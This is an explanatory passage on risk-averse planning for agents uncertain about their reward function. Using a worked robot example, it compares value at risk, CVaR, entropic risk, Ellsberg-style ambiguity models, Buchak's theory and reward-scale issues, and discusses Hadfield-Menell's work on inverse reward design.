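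| Mean | none | 5.8 | never |
| Worst case | none | −20 | always |
| Mean minus k standard deviations | k = 1 | −3.0 | k is above 0.09 |
| Value at risk | α = 0.9 | 6 | α is above 0.9 |
| CVaR | α = 0.9 | −20 | α is above 0.16 |
| CVaR | α = 0.6 | −0.5 | α is above 0.16 |
| Entropic risk | θ = 0.1 | −1.2 | θ is above 0.018 |
| Mean and CVaR mixed, α = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 | −7.1 | λ is below 0.97 |

The worst-case score uses only the lowest possible return and ignores the probabilities. In practice, a planner usually finds the lowest return in a finite sample from the posterior, so the sample size affects how cautious it is. Ten draws from the robot's posterior have a 35% chance of missing R3, in which case the robot takes Short. With 50 draws, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The lowest return in a sample tends to fall around some low percentile of the full distribution, so Hadfield-Menell connects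 it with value at risk. A worst-case planner that works from samples therefore does depend on the probabilities, though its designer may never have chosen a percentile.

One risk-averse rule scores each plan by its mean return minus k standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how far returns typically lie from their mean. For Short, the average squared distance from the mean of 5.8 is 0.6 × 4.2² + 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 25.8² = 77.2, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 8.8. Short's mean is only 0.8 higher than Long's, so any k above 0.09 reverses the ranking.

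This measure penalizes unexpectedly high returns as well as unexpectedly low ones. Suppose a plan returns 5 under R1 and R2 and 35 under R3. It never does worse than Long and might do much better. Its average is 8 and its standard deviation is 9, so with k = 1 it scores −1, which is below Long's score. Even a worst-case planner would not penalize the plan for the possible return of 35. A designer who worries about ruin would find it hard to justify a score that does.

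Brown and colleagues define the **value at risk** at level α as the highest return that a plan reaches with probability at least α. Short returns 6 or more with probability 0.9, so its value at risk at α = 0.9 is 6, and the robot goes straight over the terrain. The measure ignores how low the return is in the remaining 10% of cases, so Short's value at risk would still be 6 if it returned −20 million under R3 instead of −20.

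Short's score is also very sensitive to the probability of R3. If that probability rose from 0.1 to 0.101, Short would no longer return 6 with a probability of at least 0.9, so its value at risk would drop from 6 to −20.

Value at risk can also penalize hedging. For example, two plans might each return −20 under one reward function, which has probability 0.1, and 6 otherwise, with a different bad reward function for each plan. At α = 0.9, each plan has a value at risk of 6. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them has an expected return of −7 under either bad reward function. These two functions have a combined probability of 0.2, so the agent's value at risk is −7. Hedging raises the expected return under the worst reward function from −20 to −7, but lowers the value at risk from 6 to −7. This is one way value at risk fails to be what Brown and colleagues call a coherent measure.

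**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** averages the returns over the worst 1 − α share of the probability, so it measures how bad the tail is. At α = 0.9, the worst 10% for Short is all R3, so the score is −20. At α = 0.6, the worst 40% includes both R3 and R2, so the score is (0.1 × (−20) + 0.3 × 6) / 0.4 = −0.5. In the hedging example, CVaR at α = 0.9 is −20 for each plan alone and −7 for the coin toss, so hedging improves the score.

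A common shortcut is to average all returns at or below the value at risk. This works for continuous distributions and fails for a posterior made of separate candidates. At α = 0.9, the returns at or below Short's value at risk of 6 cover 40% of the probability instead of 10%, so the shortcut gives −0.5 instead of −20. Brown and colleagues use a definition that works in both cases:

CVaR = the maximum over σ of σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)

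X is the plan's return and σ is a trial threshold. The expectation is the average amount by which the return falls short of the threshold, and dividing by 1 − α gives that shortfall more weight when the chosen tail is smaller. With σ = 6 and α = 0.9, Short's return is 26 below the threshold with probability 0.1, which gives 6 − 2.6 / 0.1 = −20, the highest value any threshold gives. With σ = 10, the average shortfall is 4.2 and the result is −32.

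CVaR at α = 0.9 would still favour Long if the probability of R3 were far below 0.1, down to about 0.004. This is attractive when that probability comes from an untested prior. The drawback is that CVaR ignores everything above the tail. Even if Short returned 1,000 under R1, its CVaR at α = 0.9 would still be −20, so a robot that maximised only CVaR could turn down the pot of gold, as a worst-case planner does.

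CVaR leaves out the better cases, so Brown and colleagues mix it with the mean, giving the mean a weight of λ and CVaR a weight of 1 − λ. At α = 0.9, Short scores 5.8λ − 20(1 − λ), which exceeds 5 only if λ is above about 0.97. A robot that gave 95% of the weight to the mean would still go around. At α = 0.6, the threshold falls to about 0.87.

Caution gives up little average return in this example because Short and Long are nearly tied on average. If the robot could reach the goal only by crossing the terrain, its alternative to Short would be Stay, with a return of 0. At α = 0.9, it would then cross for any λ above about 0.78, and a moderately cautious robot would take the risk. The mixture accounts for the size of the possible gain in a way that CVaR alone does not. However, someone has to choose both λ and α, which the robot's evidence about its reward function does not determine.

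**Entropic risk.** Brown and colleagues mention this as another measure that their method could use. Its usual definition is

−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)]

where θ, a positive number, sets the degree of caution. The exponential makes low returns count for more, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of return. As θ approaches 0, the score approaches the mean, and as θ grows, it approaches the worst case. Short scores 5.4 at θ = 0.01, −1.2 at θ = 0.1 and −17.7 at θ = 1.

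Entropic risk takes every candidate's return into account, and raising any of them improves the score. Its weakness is that the worst candidate can quickly dominate the score. R3 has a probability of only 0.1, but at θ = 0.1 it contributes about two thirds of the average inside the logarithm. θ is also difficult to interpret because its meaning depends on the units of reward, whereas a person who has to approve a robot can understand "the worst tenth of the posterior".

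When the robot plans with value at risk at α = 0.9, it goes straight across the terrain, even though that standard sounds cautious. When it plans with CVaR at the same level, it goes around. A preference for caution therefore does not settle what the robot should do unless we also specify which features of a bad outcome count.

### A gridworld with one unknown tile

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues published a small example with nearly the same structure as the robot's choice. An agent in a gridworld knows the layout and is almost certain of the reward on every tile except one. Its prior for the remaining tile's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The tile lies on the shortest route from the bottom right corner to the goal in the top right corner, and a longer route avoids it. The agent sees one expert demonstration, which is equally consistent with either route being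 the best from that corner. The discount factor is 0.8, so the goal reward is worth less if the agent takes the longer route and reaches it later.

After the agent has updated on the demonstration, crossing the tile has a value of 8.0 under the mean reward and setting off on the longer route has a value of 5.2, so the mean planner crosses. When the agent instead maximizes the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the agent takes the longer route.

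The switch depends on setting k = 2. Each standard deviation takes about 2.65 off the value of crossing, so the agent starts to go around when k is slightly above 1. The robot with Short and Long switches at k = 0.09, because the difference between its plans' mean values is much smaller relative to the spread. The same value of k can therefore change the chosen plan in one problem but not in another. Bajgar and colleagues use the gridworld to illustrate what a posterior makes possible, and the example is not evidence about which route would be better for an agent over many such problems.

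Their 100 random gridworlds show more clearly what caution can miss. Over the worst 10% of the accurate posterior, the cautious policy scored 62.1 and the policy that was in fact the best scored −4.1. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, and the best policy did not avoid the others, where the posterior allowed for large negative rewards. An agent that judged policies by CVaR would have rejected the best one as too risky, though the mean planner did not find it either.

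## Whether caution belongs in the beliefs or in the objective

The standard objection to every risk measure comes from expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, one can assign numbers, called utilities, to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. These utilities already reflect the person's attitude to risk because they are derived from choices among gambles.

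Suppose the robot's returns are utilities in this sense for the engineer who owns it. She is then indifferent between a certain 5 and a gamble that yields 10 with probability 5/6 and −20 with probability 1/6, since the gamble also averages 5. Ruin is scored as low as −20 because she dreads it. If the robot scores Short by CVaR, it penalizes ruin a second time and takes a detour that she would consider a mistake.

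Perhaps she would refuse that gamble and accept the risk of ruin only if the chance of 10 were 99%. In that case the table should list −490 instead of −20, because 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 490 = 5. Short then averages −41.2, and the mean planner goes around without needing a risk measure. On this view, any good reason for caution is a reason to change a return or a probability, not the rule that combines them.

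### Rewards that nobody calibrated

Nobody learns a reward function from choices among gambles. If a person compares two trajectories whose total rewards differ by 30 (10 and −20, for example), the usual model of comparisons predicts about one mistake in ten trillion answers. If the rewards differ by 500 (10 and −490), it predicts practically none, so a thousand answers would look the same in both cases. Such comparisons can establish that ruin is worse than a harmless crossing, but they give almost no information about how much worse, which is exactly what the choice between Short and Long depends on. A designer who writes the reward by hand has a similar problem, since she adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks right on her test maps, and many different numbers would achieve that.

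This weakens the charge of double-counting, because the returns may not contain anyone's attitude to risk. But it is only a weak argument for risk aversion, because an uncalibrated −20 could be too low as easily as too high. A defender of the mean can also answer that uncertainty about the size of a loss is more reward uncertainty, which the agent should handle by adding candidate reward functions with larger and smaller losses, giving them probabilities, and averaging.

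### Ellsberg's urns

Another way to reply is to accept the utilities but question the probabilities. Leonard Savage had extended expected utility to events with unknown odds by showing that a person who obeys certain axioms acts as if she had a probability for every event. Under the relevant axiom, the sure-thing principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect the choice between them.

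In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that violate the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets only adds a prize for yellow to each bet in the first pair, so under the principle the preference should not reverse. No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices, because red would have to be both more and less likely than black.

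People who choose this way can explain that they know the odds of red and of "black or yellow", but not of the other two bets. Ellsberg called this lack of information "ambiguity" and proposed a rule for scoring bets under it. The person forms a best estimate of the probabilities and keeps a set of other distributions that she can't confidently rule out. She scores each bet by ρ times its expected value under the best estimate plus (1 − ρ) times its lowest expected value over the set, where ρ is her confidence in the estimate. With a utility of 6 for the prize and 0 for nothing, the scores are as follows.

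| Bet | Best estimate | Lowest value | Score, ρ = 1/4 | Score, ρ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The rule reproduces the common choices, and the gaps shrink as confidence grows. It has the same form as the mixture of mean and CVaR in the last section. If all three reward functions are possible, the rule gives Short the same score as the mixture does at α = 0.9, with ρ in place of λ, so the robot again goes around unless it is almost certain of its best estimate.

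Ellsberg answered the charge of double-counting in a dialogue. A follower of Savage asks a cautious person, "Why are you double-counting the 'worst' possibilities?", since her probability estimates already include them. She replies that she has little evidence for those estimates. She would bet on them for pennies, but when the stakes are high she prefers actions whose expected value doesn't depend much on which of the reasonable distributions is right, as long as they sacrifice little expected value under her best guess. In her view, utilities capture her attitude to risk when the odds are known, and she gives bad cases extra weight because she doesn't trust the odds.

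The robot largely fits that description, because its probability of 0.1 for ruinous terrain is just its prior, which it hasn't updated on any evidence. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) go further in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* and argue that when people lack the information to form a prior, it is more rational to admit this than to pretend to have one.

Ellsberg reported that many thoughtful people stuck to their choices after reflection, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, but he left open whether they were right to. He also conceded that his rule favours familiar courses of action over new ones, "even perhaps at high risk", because the odds of a familiar course seem better known.

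Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information, which most economists would consider absurd. Aversion to information would be a problem for an agent that is supposed to learn what people want. A coin toss can also remove ambiguity in some cases. If an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, a person can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, and her chance of winning is then 50% whatever the urn contains. She gains nothing if she already thinks the two colours equally likely, but an ambiguity-averse person has a reason to prefer the coin.

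### Two theories of ambiguity aversion

Ellsberg offered a rule that fits the choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived a related one from axioms. They weaken the axiom of independence, which requires that if a person prefers f to g, she also prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for any h. They require this only when h yields the same thing in every state, because mixing with any other h might hedge one option and not the other. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which requires that if she is indifferent between f and g, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. Together with standard conditions such as transitivity and continuity, these axioms hold exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors.

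In worst-case planning, the set contains every distribution over the candidates. A smaller set allows moderate caution. Suppose the robot is confident only that R3 has a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 and that R1 is twice as likely as R2. Short's expected return then ranges from 7.2 down to 2.9, and the robot goes around. If the upper limit were 0.12, Short's lowest expected return would be 5.2 and the robot would cross. The possible return of −20 affects the choice only through the expected returns that the robot can't rule out.

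The weak point of this theory is its set of priors. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, object that the set mixes what a person knows with how she feels about ambiguity. An agent may have a larger set because it has less information or because it dislikes ambiguity more, and its choices don't reveal which. If the set represents information alone, every agent must have the same extreme attitude to ambiguity, judging each option only by the prior that is worst for it.

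Their alternative separates the two. It scores an option f by

V(f) = E_μ [ φ( E_π [ u(f) ] ) ]

The inner expectation is the option's expected utility if π is the right probability distribution. The formula applies an increasing function φ to this expected utility, and the outer expectation then averages the results over the person's beliefs μ about which π is right. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, it penalizes spread in the inner expectations and so expresses ambiguity aversion. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain expert is the best informed. She considers this number much less firm than a 20% chance in a lottery, and wants to act more cautiously on it.

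The formula carries over to uncertain rewards almost unchanged. The inner average becomes a cell of the robot's table, the beliefs μ become the reward posterior, and φ applies to each cell in the row. The functions φ(x) = −(1/θ) exp(−θx) represent constant ambiguity aversion, and choosing by them is the same as choosing by entropic risk. The score of −1.2 for Short at θ = 0.1 is therefore also its value in the smooth model, converted back into units of return. As θ goes to infinity, the rule approaches the maxmin rule over the distributions to which μ gives positive probability.

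The smooth ambiguity model looks like the best answer to the charge of double-counting, since u handles known odds and φ handles doubt about the odds. But Epstein (2010) describes a problem for it in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, using two urns. The first holds three balls, one labelled r and the other two labelled b or g in an unknown mix. A draw from it decides how someone fills the second urn, which always has one red ball. The other two balls are one blue and one green after an r, both blue after a b, and both green after a g. People should be at least as wary of bets on the label as of bets on the colour, because they know less about the first urn. But in the smooth model, a bet on the label is a bet on which distribution is right, and the model requires expected utility for such bets. It therefore allows Ellsberg's pattern for the second urn but not for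 the first.

The same difficulty affects the robot. A smooth rule uses the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as given and applies a curved function to the returns. If the problem is that the 0.1 is unreliable, the caution should apply to the probabilities instead.

Epstein also doubts that φ is a fixed trait of a person. Suppose the first urn has 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r, and a person learns that at least 20 carry each of the other labels. She should now value a bet on blue more highly, because the situation is less ambiguous. Yet her best estimate still splits the three labels evenly, so μ has not changed, and only a change in φ can explain the new valuation. If he is right, a designer can't measure how cautious people are in one task and transfer the setting to another. A defender could put the labels into the description of the state, so that bets on them become ordinary bets, but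 Epstein answers that this would make the model's assumption untestable.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give another foundation for the smooth formula, starting from preferences over ordinary bets. They study the case where the person believes enough data would reveal the true distribution. That condition often fails for rewards, because even unlimited demonstrations may not determine the reward.

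### Aversion to known risks

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the premise that utilities must settle a person's attitude to risk, even when she knows the odds. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, the person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For Short, this gives

−20 + r(0.9) × 26 + r(0.6) × 4

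If r(p) = p, the result is the mean, 5.8. If r(p) = p², it is 2.5, and the robot goes around. CVaR is also a special case, with r(p) equal to 0 up to p = α and then rising linearly to 1 at p = 1. At α = 0.6, r(0.9) is 0.75 and r(0.6) is 0, which gives −0.5 as before.

Buchak argues that people have to decide how much a guaranteed minimum matters compared with a chance of something better, and that the value they place on each outcome separately doesn't determine this. The common defence of averaging, that gains and losses even out in the long run, is weak here because doubt about the reward function does not average out over repeated trips.

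Her theory violates the sure-thing principle, as the theories of ambiguity do. It also applies too broadly for a designer who wants caution only about the reward function. Because the function r applies to any probability, a robot that followed the theory consistently would also have to apply r to the chances of slipping wheels and gusts of wind, instead of averaging over them within each cell. A designer who wants to treat uncertainty about rewards differently from chance needs an argument about ambiguity.

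### Caution as a missing prior

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI existential risk research, host Daniel Filan asked Hadfield-Menell why his lava-avoiding robot uses risk-averse planning at all, saying, "Expected utility, man, it's the thing to do."

Hadfield-Menell's first answer was the practical one that a robot maximizing the average over possible reward functions will not behave very differently from one that follows the written reward function literally. He granted that averaging is a good idea in expectation, since for all the robot knows, the lava might be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold. Filan pointed out that whether the lava is a magic carpet is a fact about how the world works, not about rewards. He gave a cleaner example, in which the lava is bad only because people want to touch the robot afterwards and would burn their hands.

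Hadfield-Menell then said that someone who believes in expected utility can still justify risk aversion as a way to bring in prior knowledge about the kinds of failure that can happen. His method uses a bell-shaped prior over rewards "because we're being lazy", when a better prior would have heavy tails that allow for catastrophe. Risk aversion gives much of the benefit of that better prior without anyone having to write it down.

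Filan objected that heavy tails would not be enough if they were symmetric, and the robot example supports him. The mean planner prefers Short to Long as long as the terrain's average reward per stretch is above −3.5, and the average is now −3.1. Moving 0.01 of probability from R1 to a new candidate at −100 per stretch lowers the average to −4.1, so the robot goes around. Moving another 0.01 to a candidate at +100 returns the average to −3.1, and the robot crosses again. A mean planner becomes cautious only if the prior is asymmetric, with disasters larger or more likely than windfalls.

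Hadfield-Menell agreed that the tail would have to be heavy on the low side only. He said that choosing such a tail means adjusting the mathematics to get the behaviour one wants, and that it might be easier to change the objective. He compared risk aversion to corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Both seem intuitively desirable, he said, and several theories might turn out to justify them. He also argued that conservative planning is probably better in expectation if the part of a system that pursues goals works with simplified representations of the world.

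Both of his reasons are based on what works best on average, so he and Filan disagree less than the opening question suggests. Filan's standard still holds, and they disagree about whether a designer can write the correct prior.

In an online discussion among researchers about agents with reward uncertainty, one participant reached a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point, arguing for caution in both the beliefs and the objective. He favored a pessimistic prior, which supplies the missing asymmetry, because people have already shaped their surroundings to suit them, so large or unfamiliar changes will mostly be for the worse and a few could be catastrophic. He argued that even with this prior, the agent should not maximize the average, because an agent that searches through many options will tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated. It should instead maximize a cautious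 lower bound, which with millions of independent options would lie about five standard deviations below the mean.

The person replying separated three mechanisms that this proposal had treated as one. The first is the optimizer's curse, the tendency to pick overestimated options, for which the natural remedy is to correct the estimates. The correction changes the choice only if it differs between options, and it was not clear where the differences would come from. The second is the value of information, which gives an uncertain agent a reason to ask before acting and follows from reward uncertainty without special programming. The third is risk aversion, in which a designer deliberately makes the agent more conservative than it would be if it planned with the average. The person replying thought risk aversion was unnecessary in principle, since the other mechanisms could provide the same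 benefits, but possibly worth having as a safety margin. The first participant largely agreed that a sufficiently rational agent would already reason this way. Both still worried about whether anyone could build such an agent.

### CVaR as a change of probabilities

A second definition of CVaR makes risk-averse planning look even more like planning with the mean. Let p₁, p₂, … be the posterior probabilities of the candidate reward functions, and consider every set of probabilities q₁, q₂, … in which no qᵢ exceeds pᵢ / (1 − α). CVaR at level α is the plan's lowest average return under any of these sets.

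At α = 0.6, each new probability can be at most 2.5 times the old one, so R3 can go up to 0.25 and R2 to 0.75. The worst case for Short gives both their maximum, which leaves nothing for R1. The average is then 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−20) = −0.5.

In this form, CVaR is a case of the maxmin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, with a set of priors built around the posterior. α then represents how far wrong the probabilities might be, which a designer can argue about. The robot switches to Long at α = 0.16, where the limit is a factor of 1.19. This means it takes Long once it plans for the probability of ruin being up to about a fifth higher than its estimate, with the other bad case raised in proportion.

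The weights so far belong to one plan, and another plan might have a different least favourable set. The minimax theorem, also due to von Neumann, shows that for the best plan a single set of weights is enough. For finitely many candidates and a finite decision process, it states that

max over π of min over q of Σ qᵢ ρ(π, rᵢ) = min over q of max over π of Σ qᵢ ρ(π, rᵢ)

The theorem applies because the sum is linear in the policy's occupancies and in the weights, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets. Call the common value v, let π* be a policy that achieves the maximum on the left, and let q* be weights that achieve the minimum on the right. π* averages at least v under q*, because v is its lowest average under any permitted weights. But no policy averages more than v under q*, so π* is optimal for the mean under q*.

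An agent that maximizes CVaR therefore behaves like a mean planner with a tilted posterior. For the robot at α = 0.6, q* can be the weights 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Under these weights, the terrain is worth −6.25 per stretch, and an ordinary planner given that reward function takes the long route. Mixing CVaR with the mean still tilts the posterior, but less. With half the weight on each, the probabilities for Short become 0.3, 0.525 and 0.175, and Short scores 2.65.

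Plans can tie under the tilted posterior, which then doesn't fully determine the choice between them. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, plan A returns 10 and 0 under them, and plan B returns 0 and 10. At α = 0.5, each plan has a CVaR of 0, but a coin toss between them has an expected return of 5 under both reward functions, so its CVaR is 5. Here q* is the original posterior, and A, B and the coin toss all average 5 under it. A mean planner using q* could therefore pick any of the three, but only the coin toss maximizes CVaR.

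A larger difference is that the tilt depends on the available plans as well as the evidence. Suppose a second robot, with the same posterior, can open a repair station beside the terrain. The station returns −4 if the terrain is harmless, 6 if it is mildly bad and 26 if it is ruinous, because damaged travellers need it. Its average return is 2, so a mean planner opens it. Its CVaR at α = 0.6 is −4, so a cautious planner stays put, which returns 0. The first robot has in effect raised the probability of ruin to 0.25, and the second has lowered it to 0. No single set of probabilities would make a mean planner both take the detour and turn down the station.

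Ellsberg noticed that the probabilities implied by his own decision rule depend on the bet. With ρ = 1/4, a person who bets on black acts as if black had a probability of 1/12. When she bets on "red or yellow", she acts as if her chance of winning were 5/12, which leaves 7/12 for black. He didn't think she believed either figure for black. In his view she is conservative rather than pessimistic. She doesn't expect the worst, but chooses to act as though it were somewhat more likely than she estimates.

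A single robot that made both decisions together would choose differently again. Crossing and opening the station returns 6, 12 and 6 under the three reward functions, so its CVaR is 6, compared with 5 for the detour alone. Opening the station offsets the loss from crossing if the terrain is ruinous. A CVaR planner accounts for this only if it evaluates the two decisions as one plan, whereas a mean planner gets the same answer whether it evaluates them together or separately.

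Pessimistic beliefs and risk aversion also lead to different choices about the repair station. If the robot raises its probability of R3 to 0.2, with R1 still twice as likely as R2, it avoids the terrain, and the station's average return rises to about 4.7. A designer who thinks her prior understates catastrophes should want both effects. A risk-averse robot takes the detour but turns down the station, so risk aversion is an imperfect substitute for the prior that Hadfield-Menell found hard to write.

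## The choice of zero and of scale

Both kinds of planner combine numbers from different columns of the robot's table. This makes sense only if 5 under R1 and 5 under R3 are the same amount of reward, measured from the same zero. The table is built on this assumption, since Stay returns 0 and each stretch of ordinary ground returns −1 under all three reward functions. Most evidence about what people want can't confirm that the reward functions share a zero or a scale.

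### What behaviour leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have an arbitrary zero and scale, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive factor, leaves every choice among gambles unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even a complete record of a person's preferences among gambles over trajectories determines the returns only up to an additive constant and a positive factor.

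The constant can enter the rewards through a device called potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for states where the task ends, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because everything after the starting state cancels in pairs. All plans that start in the same state therefore gain or lose the same amount. A bonus for every step is a different matter when plans vary in length. Adding 1 to the reward for each stretch of ground would raise Short by 2 and Long by 7, so the two would tie at 12 under R1. The harmless constant is one that every plan collects in full, such as a bonus for switching the robot on.

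Optimal behaviour reveals less about rewards than preferences among gambles do. If an expert who knows the true reward function always goes around the terrain, the robot can conclude that the terrain is worth less than −3.5 per stretch, but not whether it is worth −4 or −400.

In the usual model of comparisons, a person makes fewer mistakes the further apart two trajectories are in total reward, so a robot that knows how noisy the person is can infer the scale of the rewards from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can therefore carry more information than perfect ones, which show only the order. If the person can also compare pieces of behaviour of any length, including an empty one, the answers also determine the zero. These results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the robot doesn't know the noise parameter β, it can't recover the scale,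 because doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the predicted answers unchanged.

The choice of zero and scale doesn't matter for an agent with a single reward function, because adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive factor doesn't change which plan is best. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the agent learned. The choice becomes a problem when a planner combines several reward functions, each with its own arbitrary zero and unit.

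### What each change does to the two planners

If R3 includes a bonus of 30 that every plan collects, then under R3 Short returns 10, Long 35 and Stay 30. Nobody's preferences have changed, since Long is still 25 better than Short if the terrain is ruinous. If R3 instead uses units half as large, all its returns double. The table shows each plan's score in both cases.

| Plan | Mean | Mean, R3 + 30 | Mean, R3 × 2 | Worst case | Worst case, R3 + 30 | Worst case, R3 × 2 |
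|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5.8 | 8.8 | 3.8 | −20 | 6 | −40 |
| Long | 5 | 8 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant raises every mean by 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the mean planner still takes Short. The worst-case planner switches from Long to Short, because Short's lowest entry is no longer the one under R3. Any constant above 25 causes this switch. CVaR at α = 0.9 is no more robust to the constant, which raises Short's score on that measure from −20 to 6.

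Doubling R3 makes the mean planner switch from Short to Long. For this planner, multiplying a reward function by a factor has the same effect as multiplying its probability by that factor and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Doubling R3 therefore amounts to raising the probability of ruin from 0.1 to about 0.18, past the 0.13 at which Long becomes the better plan on average. An error of a third in the scale of a reward function can make a robot choose the wrong plan, even if its estimate of the posterior is accurate to three decimal places.

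Adding a constant to one reward function therefore doesn't change which plan has the highest mean, but rescaling one can. Either change can alter the worst-case choice, though doubling R3 does not do so here. Suppose plan A returns 4 and 10 under two reward functions and plan B returns 6 and 5. Worst-case planning picks B. If the second reward function is halved, A returns 4 and 5 and B returns 6 and 2.5, so worst-case planning picks A.

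### Hadfield-Menell's failed first attempt

The problem with constants first appeared as a bug. Hadfield-Menell recalled in his interview with Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning for inverse reward design "totally failed" and that he took a long time to find out why. Adding a constant to a reward function does not change the probability that his model of the designer assigns to the evidence. He drew samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one candidate to the next in small random steps. Because the evidence did not constrain the constant, it drifted randomly, and each sampled reward function ended up with a different one.

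Suppose the sampler had attached constants of −40 to R1, 10 to R2 and 25 to R3. Short would return −30, 16 and 5, Long −35, 15 and 30, and Stay −40, 10 and 25. Every plan's lowest return is now under R1, so the worst-case planner considers only R1, the one reward function under which the terrain is harmless, and takes Short. When the constants vary more than the real returns, the minimum always comes from the sample with the lowest constant.

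Hadfield-Menell first told Filan that these constants would also spoil an ordinary average over samples. Filan objected that the average of a return plus a constant is the average return plus the average constant, which is the same for every plan. In the example the constants average −18.5, so Short scores −12.7 and Long −13.5, still 0.8 apart. Hadfield-Menell replied that the constants would cancel only with enough samples. Filan said that ten would be enough, and in fact the constants cancel exactly with any number. Hadfield-Menell then conceded that they might cancel in expectation and said that the serious problem arose with risk aversion.

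He fixed this by choosing a point on which all the reward functions must agree. He found that this choice also determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain. He said that a designer who wants different behaviour in that case must specify it, because the robot lacks the evidence to infer it.

### Reference plans

A reference plan supplies the zero point. Under each reward function, the planner subtracts the reference plan's return from every plan's return, so the reference scores 0 and any constant added to all the returns cancels. Another plan has a worst case above 0 only if it beats the reference under every sampled reward function, so a worst-case planner keeps the reference unless it finds such a plan.

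| Reference plan | Short's worst case | Long's worst case | Stay's worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −20 | 5 | 0 | Long |
| Long | −25 | 0 | −5 | Long |
| Short | 0 | −5 | −10 | Short |

With Short as the reference plan, a robot using the most cautious rule available drives straight over terrain that may ruin it. Going around would earn 5 less reward than Short if the terrain is harmless, and the robot takes Short to avoid that loss. The rule makes the robot reluctant to depart from the reference plan, even when that plan is unsafe.

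CVaR makes the reference easier to leave, except when the designer uses the mean planner's own choice as the reference. A plan's CVaR never exceeds its mean, so a plan can replace the reference only if it has a higher mean. No plan has a higher mean than the mean planner's choice, so the risk-averse robot behaves exactly like a mean planner at any α or λ.

A reference plan also reduces the problems caused by scale. Multiplying a reward function by a positive factor can't change whether a plan beats the reference under that function. Scale therefore doesn't affect whether a worst-case planner leaves the reference, but it can affect which plan the planner chooses when several beat the reference under every reward function.

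Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways of setting the zero. Shifting all the feature counts by a fixed amount adds a different constant to the return under each set of weights, so they describe the problem in terms of features. They also prove that such a shift in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged, so the robot can't infer from the designer's reward function where the zero belongs.

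The simplest option gives the initial state a value of 0 under every reward function. A very uncertain robot then tries to stay where it is. This is sensible for a robot in a field but less so for a car in the fast lane, where stopping may be the worst thing to do under every plausible reward function.

Another option subtracts the average feature counts the robot would collect in training under the written reward function. When in doubt, the robot then tries to reproduce the mix of features it met in training. The reference need not be a route on the new map. For example, a training trip that crossed four stretches of ordinary ground and reached the goal would return 8 under R1, R2 and R3. Subtracting 8 from every cell gives Short a worst case of −28 and Long a worst case of −3, so the robot still goes around.

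The last option subtracts the logarithm of a normalizing constant, the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories. The result is the trajectory's log probability under a model in which a person chooses each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(return). The robot thus prefers trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under each reward function. If only Short, Long and Stay are available, the subtracted amounts are about 10.0 for R1, 6.3 for R2 and 5.0 for R3. These are close to the best available return in each column because the largest exponential makes up most of each sum. After the subtraction, the worst cases are about −25 for Short, −5 for Long and −10 for Stay.

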